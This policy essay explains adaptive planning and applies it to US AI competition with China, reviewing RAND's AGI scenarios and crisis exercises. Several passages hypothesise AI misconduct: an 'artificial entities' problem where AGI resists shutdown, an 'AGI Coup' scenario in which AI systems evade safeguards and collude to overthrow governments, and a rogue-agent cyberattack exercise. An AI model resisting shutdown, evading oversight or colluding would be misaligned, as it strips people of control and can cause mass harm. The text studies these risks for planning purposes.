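# Assumptions, signposts and triggers in US strategy for AI competition with China

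## How adaptive planning works

Adaptive planning is a family of methods for making long-term commitments when the future is too uncertain to pick a single best plan. Planners write down a strategy's assumptions, decide in advance which observations would show that an assumption has failed, and prepare how the strategy should change if that happens. The methods developed in American military planning at the end of the Cold War and in Dutch and British work on water and flood defence. With some adjustments, they also suit US strategy toward China's artificial intelligence (AI) program.

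US strategy rests on beliefs that are hard to check. American officials have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, partly to preserve a lead, meaning the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of the other's. Analysts usually count a lead in months, but whether it exists and how long it is depend on what they measure, such as test scores or the number of chips in use. How much a lead matters depends on takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, usually because AI does the research. A three-month lead might decide a great deal if takeoff is close, but may make little difference if takeoff is distant or slow. It is also unclear whether China's leaders are racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ) or care more about spreading existing systems through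 the economy.

No forecast can settle these questions, because the pace of research depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, each side keeps part of its work secret, and each side's intentions shift with its reading of the other's. A government still has to adopt a posture, or overall stance toward its rival. Postures range from denial and racing to joint restraint, and doing nothing also counts as one.

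### Finding what a plan rests on

RAND, a nonprofit American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. The Army wanted doctrine for a world up to 30 years away. Its planners had been extrapolating trends into a most likely future, but the collapse of the Soviet bloc made that approach hard to defend. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for testing and repairing existing plans rather than writing new ones. Planners identify what a plan assumes about the world, then look for events that would make those assumptions false.

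Adaptive planning begins with a search for assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as any assertion about the future on which current operations or plans depend, whether or not it is true. They leave truth out of the definition because people argue vehemently that their own judgments are facts. To find assumptions, planners read the documents, interview the drafters and look for choices that could reasonably have gone another way. For example, an army that stresses offensive operations must believe something about its enemies that makes attacking worthwhile. A promise to train the best possible soldiers reveals no such belief, since no army would choose the opposite. In the Army's draft concept for future warfare, RAND's team and the drafters agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of which the drafters had left unstated. When Dewar and colleagues later reviewed a sample of the list,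 they judged that only the unstated assumptions were arguably important. One of these was that the United States would have at least rough parity with any enemy in long-range weapons.

The next step narrows the list to assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. The term comes from Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*; the earlier report had used "important", which invited confusion. The Army put great effort into fighting alongside allies, for instance, but it would have operated the same way if it fought alone, so the assumption of allied help was not load-bearing. An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could break it within the planning period. RAND's team deliberately set a low bar for what counted as plausible. They asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years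 of sleep and being allowed ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's missions had become. The questions showed what the experts thought could change. Dewar and colleagues warn against discarding unlikely failures early. During the Cold War, few planners would have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for American troops to leave Europe.

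To apply this to AI, suppose a government plans to hold back its most capable system for six months of safety testing because it believes its developers are a year ahead of a rival's. That assumption is load-bearing because, if the lead were only two months, the government would have to shorten the tests, ask the rival for a matching delay or accept falling behind. It is also vulnerable, since the rival could catch up well within the planning period by stealing the system or using a cheaper training method.

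For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners then choose signposts, which are observable signs of whether the assumption still holds. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and genuine, and expect ambiguity to cause more trouble than deceit. In one future they imagined, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Even seven UN interventions in a row would leave room for doubt that this was happening, so somebody has to weigh the instances for and against. Weapons technology gave clearer signs, because tests and deployments are visible and engineers know roughly how long a demonstrated weapon takes to reach the field. Even so, the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War came as a surprise.

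The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell found an unusually good signpost when it was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The platform would lose much of its value if relations with Moscow improved and cheap Soviet gas entered Western Europe. Shell's planners reasoned that this would require reformers in charge, and they drew up a list of candidates that included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser. Rival companies could read the same news, but Shell had already worked out what it would mean.

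Planners also prepare shaping actions, which are steps taken now to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which are steps taken now to limit the damage if it fails. Dewar gives the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. The Army could shape its future by funding research to keep its long-range weapons effective. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the Troll platform and by refusing to buy other oil companies at premium prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. In the invented AI case, guarding the system against theft is a shaping action, and designing and rehearsing a shorter test program to be held in reserve is a hedging action.

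Hedges take the most work, because planners must imagine in detail a world in which the assumption has already failed, and plan again from there. With *M* ways for assumptions to fail, there are 2^*M* − 1 combinations, so ten possible failures give 1,023 worlds. Dewar and colleagues cut this to *M* by treating each failure alone, except where a particular combination clearly needs attention. This shortcut is sensible for an army's planning staff but weak for AI strategy, where beliefs about takeoff, the lead and the rival's intent could easily fail together. For example, a sudden takeoff in the rival's laboratories might end the lead and change what the rival's leaders want in the same month.

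To decide which actions can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption might fail, how well anyone could see the failure coming, and how long the action would take to work. Planners can wait for a warning if it would arrive early enough to complete the action. They can also wait if there would be no warning but the action is quick. Any other action is a candidate for starting now. In competition with a rival, two delays use up warning time. The observation lag is the time between a development in the rival's program and its reliable detection. The decision lag is the time between detection and an action taking effect.

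There is little evidence that the method works, as its inventors admit. Dewar and colleagues note that following one plan over the years cannot prove a planning method's worth without a competing plan for comparison. Dewar offers cases instead. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to study a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. The company was less surprised than it might have been, but still not entirely prepared.

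### Tipping points and pathways

Assumption-based planning helps planners recognize when a plan is in trouble, but it offers much less guidance on which actions should replace the plan, and in what order. Two later methods provided that guidance, and *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined them into one.

The older of the two is adaptive policymaking, which Walker, Rahman and Cave set out in 2001, building directly on RAND's method. As Haasnoot and colleagues describe it, planners state their objectives, draft a basic plan, and immediately strengthen it with shaping, hedging and similar actions. They then monitor signposts, each of which has a trigger, the value or event at which a prepared action or a review is due. For a picnic, the weather forecast is a signpost, and a 60% chance of rain could be the trigger for moving it indoors. Planners sort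 the prepared responses by how much they change the plan. A defensive action leaves the basic plan unchanged, a corrective action adjusts it, and a capitalizing action exploits an unexpected opportunity. The most drastic response is reassessment, which is due when the analysis behind the plan is clearly no longer valid. Adaptive policymaking offers little guidance on how to sequence actions or whether to hedge now or only monitor.

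Adaptation pathways, the other approach that adaptive planning builds on, supply the sequence of policies. The central idea is the tipping point, the condition beyond which a policy no longer meets its objective. For a sea wall, the condition might be a certain rise in water level. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when a policy reaches its tipping point its sell-by date, which depends on the scenario. A rough estimate is enough, for example that a tipping point should arrive in about 50 years, at the earliest in 40 and at the latest in 60.

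A pathway is a sequence of policies in which each can be replaced as it nears its tipping point. Planners draw the possible pathways like a metro map, with time along the bottom, a line for each policy, terminals at the tipping points, and transfer stations where one policy can replace another. In Haasnoot and colleagues' example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would last the full century in every scenario, and Action C would in all but one. Action B would reach its tipping point within about five years, forcing another switch. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs, benefits and side effects of the nine resulting pathways. Whether a cheap, short-lived action is worthwhile can depend on whether it lets planners switch to other policies later.

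The main danger the map reveals is that one choice can rule out later options. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to the IJsselmeer, the lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. Existing policy should suffice for about 30 years, and improvements could add roughly ten more. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea, which would also store more water for droughts, or hold its level down with very large pumps. Choosing the pumps would rule out later options that rely on a higher lake. This kind of path dependence can lead to lock-in, where reversing a policy becomes impossible or far more costly than when it was adopted. Haasnoot and colleagues present the case as a first, simplified test that relied partly on expert judgment, so it shows how the method works but not how well a government would follow it, for which London offers better evidence.

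### The Thames Estuary, with numbers

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London that close against storm tides. Planning and building the Barrier and its associated defences took 30 years after the floods of 1953, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008). The Barrier's designers meant it to withstand at least a 1-in-1,000-year storm surge until 2030. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to decide what should come next.

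Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* explains why the agency did not simply build for the best climate projection. The investments could reach £9 billion and would be irreversible, while the projections left out processes that might matter, such as the behaviour of ice sheets. So the project team began with the defences and asked at what water level each would fail. It identified four thresholds: the limit of the existing walls and embankments, the level at which the Barrier as designed would fall below the once-in-1,000-years standard, the engineering limit of a modified Barrier, and a rise of about five metres in mean sea level, at which London in its current form would be difficult to defend.

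The team waited until then to ask how fast the water might rise. Experts first put the worst plausible increase in extreme water levels at 4.2 metres by 2100. Later modelling cut that to 2.7 metres and gave 0.9 metres as the most likely figure, but the recommendations for near-term decisions stayed the same. This is an advantage of the method, because a plan built around the 4.2-metre forecast would have needed rewriting.

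The original plan grouped its measures into four packages, which Canada in a Changing Climate, a Canadian assessment of climate adaptation, describes as answers to different amounts of sea-level rise. The agency now lists seven options for the end of the century. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes them:

- improve the existing Barrier so that it can manage higher storm tides;
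- improve it later, and first create four storage areas in the marshes to lower the peak of a storm tide;
- build a new barrier with one set of gates, either at Long Reach or at Gravesend Reach, both downstream;
- build a barrier with two sets of gates and ship locks at either of those sites, or convert the existing one to that design.

What separates these options in practice is how often the gates must close. A single set of gates copes with occasional storm tides. Two sets, with locks for shipping, could also keep out many ordinary high tides, which a much higher sea would require. Current projections do not justify the extra expense, but the agency expects London to need a double-gated barrier by 2120 whichever option it picks first. The choice is therefore between first legs of a longer pathway. The agency's deadlines follow from the tipping points of the existing defences:

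| Deadline | What must be ready | Tipping point behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Walls downstream of the Barrier, raised by about 30 to 60 cm | Downstream walls stop meeting the standard against storm tides |
| 2050 | Walls upstream, some raised by about 50 cm | Some upstream walls become too low for regular high tides |
| 2070 | The chosen end-of-century option, and downstream walls raised by a further 100 to 150 cm | The existing Barrier stops giving the required protection |
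| 2090 | Some upstream walls, raised by a further 50 cm | Regular high tides again exceed the upstream walls |
| 2120 | A barrier with two sets of gates and locks | Higher upstream walls would change the riverside too much |

If the sea rises faster than projected, the dates move earlier but the heights stay the same. The upstream walls also show that a policy can become unsustainable before it visibly fails. Closing the Barrier on more and more ordinary high tides could spare those walls, but it would leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable in a storm.

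Because design and construction take so long, the agency must choose its end-of-century option by 2040, 30 years before London needs it. Space on the estuary is scarce, and the agency cannot yet say which site it will use, so it wants rights to land for every option until it chooses. This is a hedge, since London would pay to keep options open even though it will never use most of them.

The Environment Agency watches ten indicators. They range from sea level and river flows to the people and property on the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The agency reviewed them in 2016 and 2021, and published a summary of a third review in August 2026. In 2021 it found that sea-level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster, according to its *Thames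 Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*.

The agency revised the plan in 2023, and the two largest changes had different causes. Improved climate models showed a greater flood risk, so the agency brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. It also brought forward the choice of an end-of-century option, from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The tipping point had not moved, since London still needs the new defence by 2070. In effect, the agency now allows 30 years for its own decision lag instead of 20. It also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between ten and 15. Monitoring water levels would not have revealed these errors, because the agency had misjudged how quickly people could act.

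The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the Barrier or building at Long Reach. In the review, newer figures showed much smaller differences in cost and benefit between the options, so the agency kept them all open and will reassess them by 2030.

Indicators and deadlines do not guarantee funding. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, up around 50% since 2012. The plan's advisory group, in a letter summarized in UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, asked ministers for a long-term funding solution and for legal standing in the planning system. More than a decade after the plan was published, London had indicators and deadlines but did not have enough authority or money to act on them.

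### When the thing watched is a rival

Adaptive planning is harder to apply to a rival state than to the Thames, where the Environment Agency can measure the water level and its written plans do not affect how the river behaves. A rival can conceal its progress, respond to a policy and study the plan behind it, and each of these weakens a different part of the method.

Signposts are less reliable when a rival can conceal its progress. Sea level has an agreed unit and public gauges, but the lead in AI has neither, and a rival can understate its progress by keeping its best system private or overstate it with a selective demonstration. Dewar and colleagues recommend signposts that are hard to misrepresent. For an AI program, that favours large physical things such as data centres and power supplies, but these are better evidence of what a rival could do than of what its researchers have done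 with them. Signposts that are harder to fake tend to be less directly related to the assumption being tested. AI planners also have less time to notice a change. London can review its indicators every five years because its decisions run 30 years ahead. If a lead in AI lasts only a few months and signs of change take as long to observe, the assumption may fail before anybody sees a sign of it.

A rival's responses make tipping points move. Engineers can calculate how much water a sea wall will hold back because raising the wall does not make the tide higher. Restricting a rival's supply of chips, however, gives the rival a reason to make its own, so the policy may shorten its own useful life. A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where standing your ground and looking fierce may prevent an attack, but backing away to get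 a head start may invite one. A government that proposes joint restraint while preparing to race runs the same risk, because the rival may see the preparations and conclude that the offer is a trick. Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping such hedges secret or delaying them until signposts show that the shaping action is failing. In AI competition, however, secret preparations can leak, and delaying them uses up warning time that a government may not have.

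Whether a government should publish its plan depends partly on who will read it. London gains by publishing its deadlines, since landowners and councils have to meet them. A government that publishes a trigger may deter its rival from crossing it, but it also tells the rival how far it can safely go. A secret trigger doesn't reveal that limit, but it can't deter the rival either. The rival might even set off a published trigger on purpose if it would prefer the response to the existing policy. Dewar and colleagues describe the same manoeuvre from the planner's side, in which an army makes one route look attractive because it wants the enemy to take it. One compromise is to announce the kind of event that would bring a response and keep the exact value private. This gives the rival less to exploit, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the government kept its word.

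### Six entries for every case

To compare cases as different as a chip rule and a diplomatic agreement, a planner can record the same six facts about each: the assumption, signpost, trigger, action, lag and reversibility. The table gives these facts for the Thames Barrier and for the invented government that wants six months of safety testing.

| Entry | Thames Barrier | Invented AI testing plan |
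|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The existing Barrier meets its standard until 2070 | The lead is about 12 months on a stated set of tests |
| Signpost | Sea level and the other indicators | The rival's test results and its access to chips |
| Trigger | The 2040 decision date, which moves if projections change | Evidence that the lead has fallen below eight months |
| Action | Choose and build one of seven options | Shorten the tests, or propose a matching delay |
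| Lag | Indicator reviews about every five years; 30 years from choice to operation | Unknown time to detect a hidden system; weeks or more to change the schedule |
| Reversibility | High while the agency only holds land, very low once it builds | High for a test schedule, very low for a system that others have copied |

The lag entry combines the observation lag with the decision lag, and the London case is a reason to distrust official estimates of the decision lag. Reversibility needs its own entry because a mistaken trigger does little harm if the action is easy to undo, and because waiting has value if the action is hard to undo. Reversibility can also change during a single action, as it does in both columns here, so the record has to show the stage after which the action can no longer be undone. Governments rarely supply all six facts. Officials may state an assumption without saying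 what would disprove it, or follow an indicator for years without attaching an action to it, and in those cases the missing entry should be left blank.

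## RAND's AGI scenarios and crisis exercises

RAND, which developed assumption-based planning for the Army, began publishing scenarios of how AI could change world politics in 2023. It has since added exercises in which officials must decide how to respond to a simulated AI emergency. This work contains many assumptions about competition with China, including two that looked much weaker within two years.

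Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) sketched four futures in *AI and Geopolitics* that differed in who controlled AI development. In one, American companies stayed ahead with little government interference. In the others, the US government took over, three Chinese organizations surprised the world with a breakthrough, or governments and companies formed an international consortium. The experts RAND consulted agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, because the United States was better at encouraging private innovation, but that China might be better at applying existing technology. Pavel and colleagues also wrote that AI lacked obvious inputs for governments to control, since companies large and small could get data and computing power.

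Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, interviewed 26 experts, whose view of China differed from that of the earlier group. Virtually all of them ranked China second only to the United States, and they credited it with a deep pool of developers, large technology companies and state support. The 2025 report also treats chip controls as a policy that could affect how many actors can build AGI. Differences between the two groups of experts may explain part of the change. The earlier beliefs still mattered for policy, because a government that ruled out a Chinese breakthrough would not plan for one, and a government that thought computing power impossible to control would have little reason to restrict chip sales. RAND did include a Chinese breakthrough in its 2023 scenarios, although its experts thought it unlikely.

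### Five problems that pull against each other

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to ask how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept that the timing is uncertain but treat AGI as technically credible, because a country that assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if it arrived. This argument for hedging holds even if AGI is improbable.

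In February 2025 the same two researchers grouped the dangers into five national security problems. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee the following month:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back.
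- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power as armed forces adopt it at scale. Military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making malware or other dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act on its own in the world, against its designers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
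- **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself cause a war, since states act on what they believe about a rival's capabilities and intentions.

Mitre proposed the list as a rubric for judging whether the next National Defense Strategy was ready for AGI. A strategy has to do tolerably well on all five problems because progress on one can unintentionally make another worse, a point Mitre made in a later talk recorded in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a crash program to get a wonder weapon first would alarm China and leave less time to check whether the system stayed under control. Locking AGI inside a few secure facilities would keep it from nonexperts but would also slow its adoption by the armed forces. A joint slowdown with China might calm the race but would be dangerous if a wonder weapon were close and China cheated.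 Anyone who proposes one of these as the whole strategy is assuming, usually without saying so, that the problems it aggravates will stay small.

### Eight worlds after AGI

The 2025 report turns these dangers into eight scenarios. Pavel and colleagues, who define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and tested them on AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They looked for the futures with the greatest impact, whether or not those were the most likely. Their interviewees disliked reducing the outcome to the United States winning or losing, and kept returning to centralization, meaning whether one actor or many can build AGI. High costs and strict chip controls tend to limit AGI to a few developers. Cheaper methods tend to let more developers build it, and theft and open release also tend to spread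 it because a trained model is a set of files that anyone can copy.

RAND's report is only loosely an exercise in assumption-based planning. Pavel and colleagues write that they "drew inspiration from" the method, and they list key assumptions under every scenario. But Dewar's planners started with a plan and looked for assumptions that would break it if they failed, whereas Pavel's team started with an imagined outcome and asked what would have to be true for it to happen. The assumptions therefore belong to the scenarios, and someone still has to work out which of them also underlie US strategy. The report does not list signposts for each scenario or set any triggers. It also takes as given that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so none of the eight scenarios tests those assumptions.

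The scenarios fill a grid:

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The United States gains in the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". Developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips and data. For this to happen, the United States has to keep its lead in research and talent, and AGI has to earn enough money to sustain private investment. Allies have to cooperate because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone, and developers have to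 keep AGI reliable. The scenario also depends on technical leadership being valuable, which Pavel and colleagues acknowledge is unclear because a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

In The New '90s, the United States has a far larger advantage, with foreign developers more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. AI proves better at attack than defence, which leads Washington to take direct control of the technology instead of letting it spread. The United States must also depend much less on other countries, stop hostile states from obtaining AGI, and align it with human intentions. AGI must not weaken the government's legitimacy at home.

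**US adversaries gain.** In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China end up with roughly equal AGI, although each tried to deny the other the means to build it. RAND counts this as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. The scenario requires AGI to be too expensive for smaller competitors but available enough for China to match the United States. The two countries have little room to coordinate on safety because they mistrust each other.

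In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China comes out ahead because AGI suits its form of government. AI makes surveillance and repression more precise, and gives leaders honest advice that frightened subordinates would withhold. Democracies struggle with unemployment and disinformation, and their privacy laws and public consultations slow adoption. China's advantage comes from using AGI throughout society, so American planners could miss it if they compared only the scores of each country's best model.

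**Both lose power.** In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to copy. Export controls fail, model files are leaked or openly published, and governments face companies, criminals and political radicals with capabilities like their own. Safety standards have little effect because the least careful developers can ignore them.

The AGI Coup scenario requires only a few companies to be in a hurry, but it depends on four linked assumptions. These are that capable AI systems develop goals that conflict with human interests, that people and technical safeguards fail to stop them, that the systems collude effectively, and that together they can overthrow existing governments. Pavel and colleagues cite some early experimental evidence that AI systems can collude, but acknowledge that the scenario goes well beyond it. They add that collusion may not be necessary, because people might voluntarily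 hand over authority to gain efficiency.

**Development halts.** In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident frightens governments into a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China sign it and then evade it, so development does not fully halt. For this scenario to occur, the accident must come early enough for restrictions to work, AGI must be too expensive for third parties to develop, and the rivalry must continue after the accident, leaving each government afraid to comply alone.

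In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees a growing American lead and the denial of advanced chips as strangulation. It takes radical action, perhaps by trying to seize Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. Pavel and colleagues compare its motives to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, but they note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which could restrain it. The scenario assumes that Chinese leaders believe they are falling behind permanently and that chip denial can hold China back.

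Several assumptions recur across the scenario grid, which makes them more useful to a planner than any single scenario. The table adds possible signposts, which RAND did not include.

| Assumption | Needed for | Fails in | Possible signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI stays expensive to build | Cold War 2, The Corked Bottle | The Wild Frontier | Money and computing power that small developers need to match a leading system |
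| Denying chips holds back a rival | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, Mushroom Cloud Computing | Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier | The rival's chip supply, and how far its best systems trail |
| Developers can keep AGI under control | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, The New '90s | The AGI Coup | AI systems evading oversight in tests or in use |
| Defence keeps pace with attack | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s | Whether AI finds software flaws faster than engineers fix them |

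The second row is ambiguous. If American analysts find that China's systems are falling further behind for lack of chips, US strategy could be succeeding and leading to The New '90s, or Mushroom Cloud Computing could be beginning. To tell these apart, analysts would need to know how China's leaders interpret the gap and whether they expect to close it, which is much harder to observe than chip shipments. Pavel and colleagues conclude by recommending investment in American leadership because it helps in several favourable scenarios, but they do not reconcile this advice with the scenario in which American leadership provokes a war.

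### Crises that double as signposts

RAND's Day After AGI exercises focus on officials' immediate decisions rather than distant outcomes. Each scenario is meant to be both an acute crisis for the United States and a signpost on the path to a world transformed by AI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so hard to specify, that the government probably cannot handle them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through incidents that require a response.

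This use of "signpost" differs from Dewar's. In assumption-based planning, a good signpost gives warning while there is still time to act, but in these exercises the sign tends to appear at the same time as the damage. By then the observation lag is over, and only the decision lag can still be shortened. The exercises are therefore better suited to rehearsing responses than to finding early warnings.

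A session lasts two hours, and its 10 to 16 participants need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they played members of the Principals Committee, the senior group on the National Security Council that makes recommendations to the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's, and unfolds in two turns. Note-takers record the judgments that decided participants' recommendations, and the capabilities and plans participants wished they had. Some groups then work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

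### Two Moonshots

RAND ran its fictional Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants first had to decide what to believe. A budget and a deadline show what China's leaders want, but reveal little about whether 12 months is enough. The company's claim depended on its definition of AGI, and a company asking for public support has a reason to choose a loose one. A government that had promised to act "when someone achieves AGI" would spend the crisis arguing about whether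 that condition had been met. A usable trigger would have to specify the tests and who runs them. If analysts took six months to establish whether the Chinese program was on schedule, half the time for a response would be gone.

Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though carrying it out would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might speed up American development but destabilize relations with China.

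Participants also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some advantage in return for an entente, an understanding with China that would serve long-term human security. The scenario could not settle this disagreement, because it concerned what AGI would do once it existed. Mitre's list contains two views of the race, that wonder weapons make it vital to be first and that systemic shifts will benefit whoever adopts the technology best.

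The practical proposals differ in how easily a government could undo them. Participants often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data. Congress or an agency could tighten energy rules again later, but classified data would be much harder to recover after a company had trained a model on it.

In 2026 RAND researchers looked for strategies that both camps might accept. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful agency, and that building such a world requires enough stability among competing powers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

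### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario is the clearest example of how learning one missing fact can reverse a policy toward China. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, investigators find that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody understands why.

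In all four runs, which began in spring 2025, participants spent the first turn asking who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want China in a broad coalition. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. Smith and colleagues report that participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since it would be hard to mobilize against China while asking for its help. Fear of further attacks also pushed participants toward more aggressive measures, and this pressure was strongest early on, when they knew least about the attack.

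In adaptive planning terms, attribution is the signpost in this scenario, and it arrives about a week late. An irreversible move against China in that week could destroy the cooperation that the second turn requires. Participants therefore looked for responses that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots. They called these options "no-regret", but only in the sense that they did not depend on who was responsible. Shutting down systems on a large scale could still do serious economic harm, and participants said they did not know how much.

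Participants also wanted several things in place before any crisis, including a way to identify the origin of an AI agent quickly and a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. A back channel requires few resources and could help in a crisis, but officials would have to open it while relations were calm enough for both sides to agree. Participants also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting American weakness during the attack. That could make the back channel less useful, because Chinese officials who saw American forces preparing to deter them might doubt an appeal for joint action.

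### What the exercises can show

These exercises are good at finding load-bearing assumptions because a facilitator can watch a group abandon its recommendation when new information contradicts what it had assumed. They also show which facts officials would want and could not get. Assumptions also shape recommendations in scenarios other than cyberattacks. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 participants and found that recommendations depended on judgments such as whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally.

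The exercises offer no evidence about how likely any of these crises is. RAND chose a rogue AI for Robot Insurgency because the potential harm is often described as very large, but conceded that it is unclear how such a loss of control would happen. Repeating the exercise would teach more about how to respond to the crisis, but not about how likely it is.

The exercises are also weak predictors of what a real government would do. Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency groups, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one group, nine of the 12 were junior analysts. RAND selected people largely for their involvement in AI policy or national security, so they may have taken the threat more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Later exercises have included more of the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises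 in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials each. But even a real minister behaves differently in a two-hour game, where a wrong decision can't kill anyone or lose votes.

The exercise's greatest weakness for strategy toward China is that nobody played China. Everyone in the Robot Insurgency runs advised an American president, and China's actions were scripted. The exercise could show that Americans would want Chinese help against a rogue AI, but not whether China would give it or how its leaders would react to an American mobilization, and the safety of a hedge depends on those reactions.

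The participants' wish lists need similar caution. Smith and colleagues collected seven main capabilities and five plans from Robot Insurgency, but participants could request these without giving anything up. They would reveal more about their priorities if they had to give up backup power systems to get fast attribution.

RAND's analysts also drew their findings from written notes and changed the scenario slightly between runs, so differences between groups are hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest that future groups could be given the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or prepared plans to criticize. If groups that learned the culprit early chose more reversible actions than groups that did not, that would be some evidence that fast attribution is worth funding.

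## Sullivan and Feldman's eight possible AI futures

RAND's exercises scripted China's behaviour, but American strategists disagree about what China is trying to do with AI and how far the technology will advance. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on January 27, 2026, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) turned these disagreements into a planning tool. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the government introduced its broad controls on chip sales to China. Tal Feldman is a Yale law student who previously built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman argue that every confident AI policy rests on hidden assumptions, and that Washington should test its policies against several futures instead of predicting one.

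### Three questions and eight worlds

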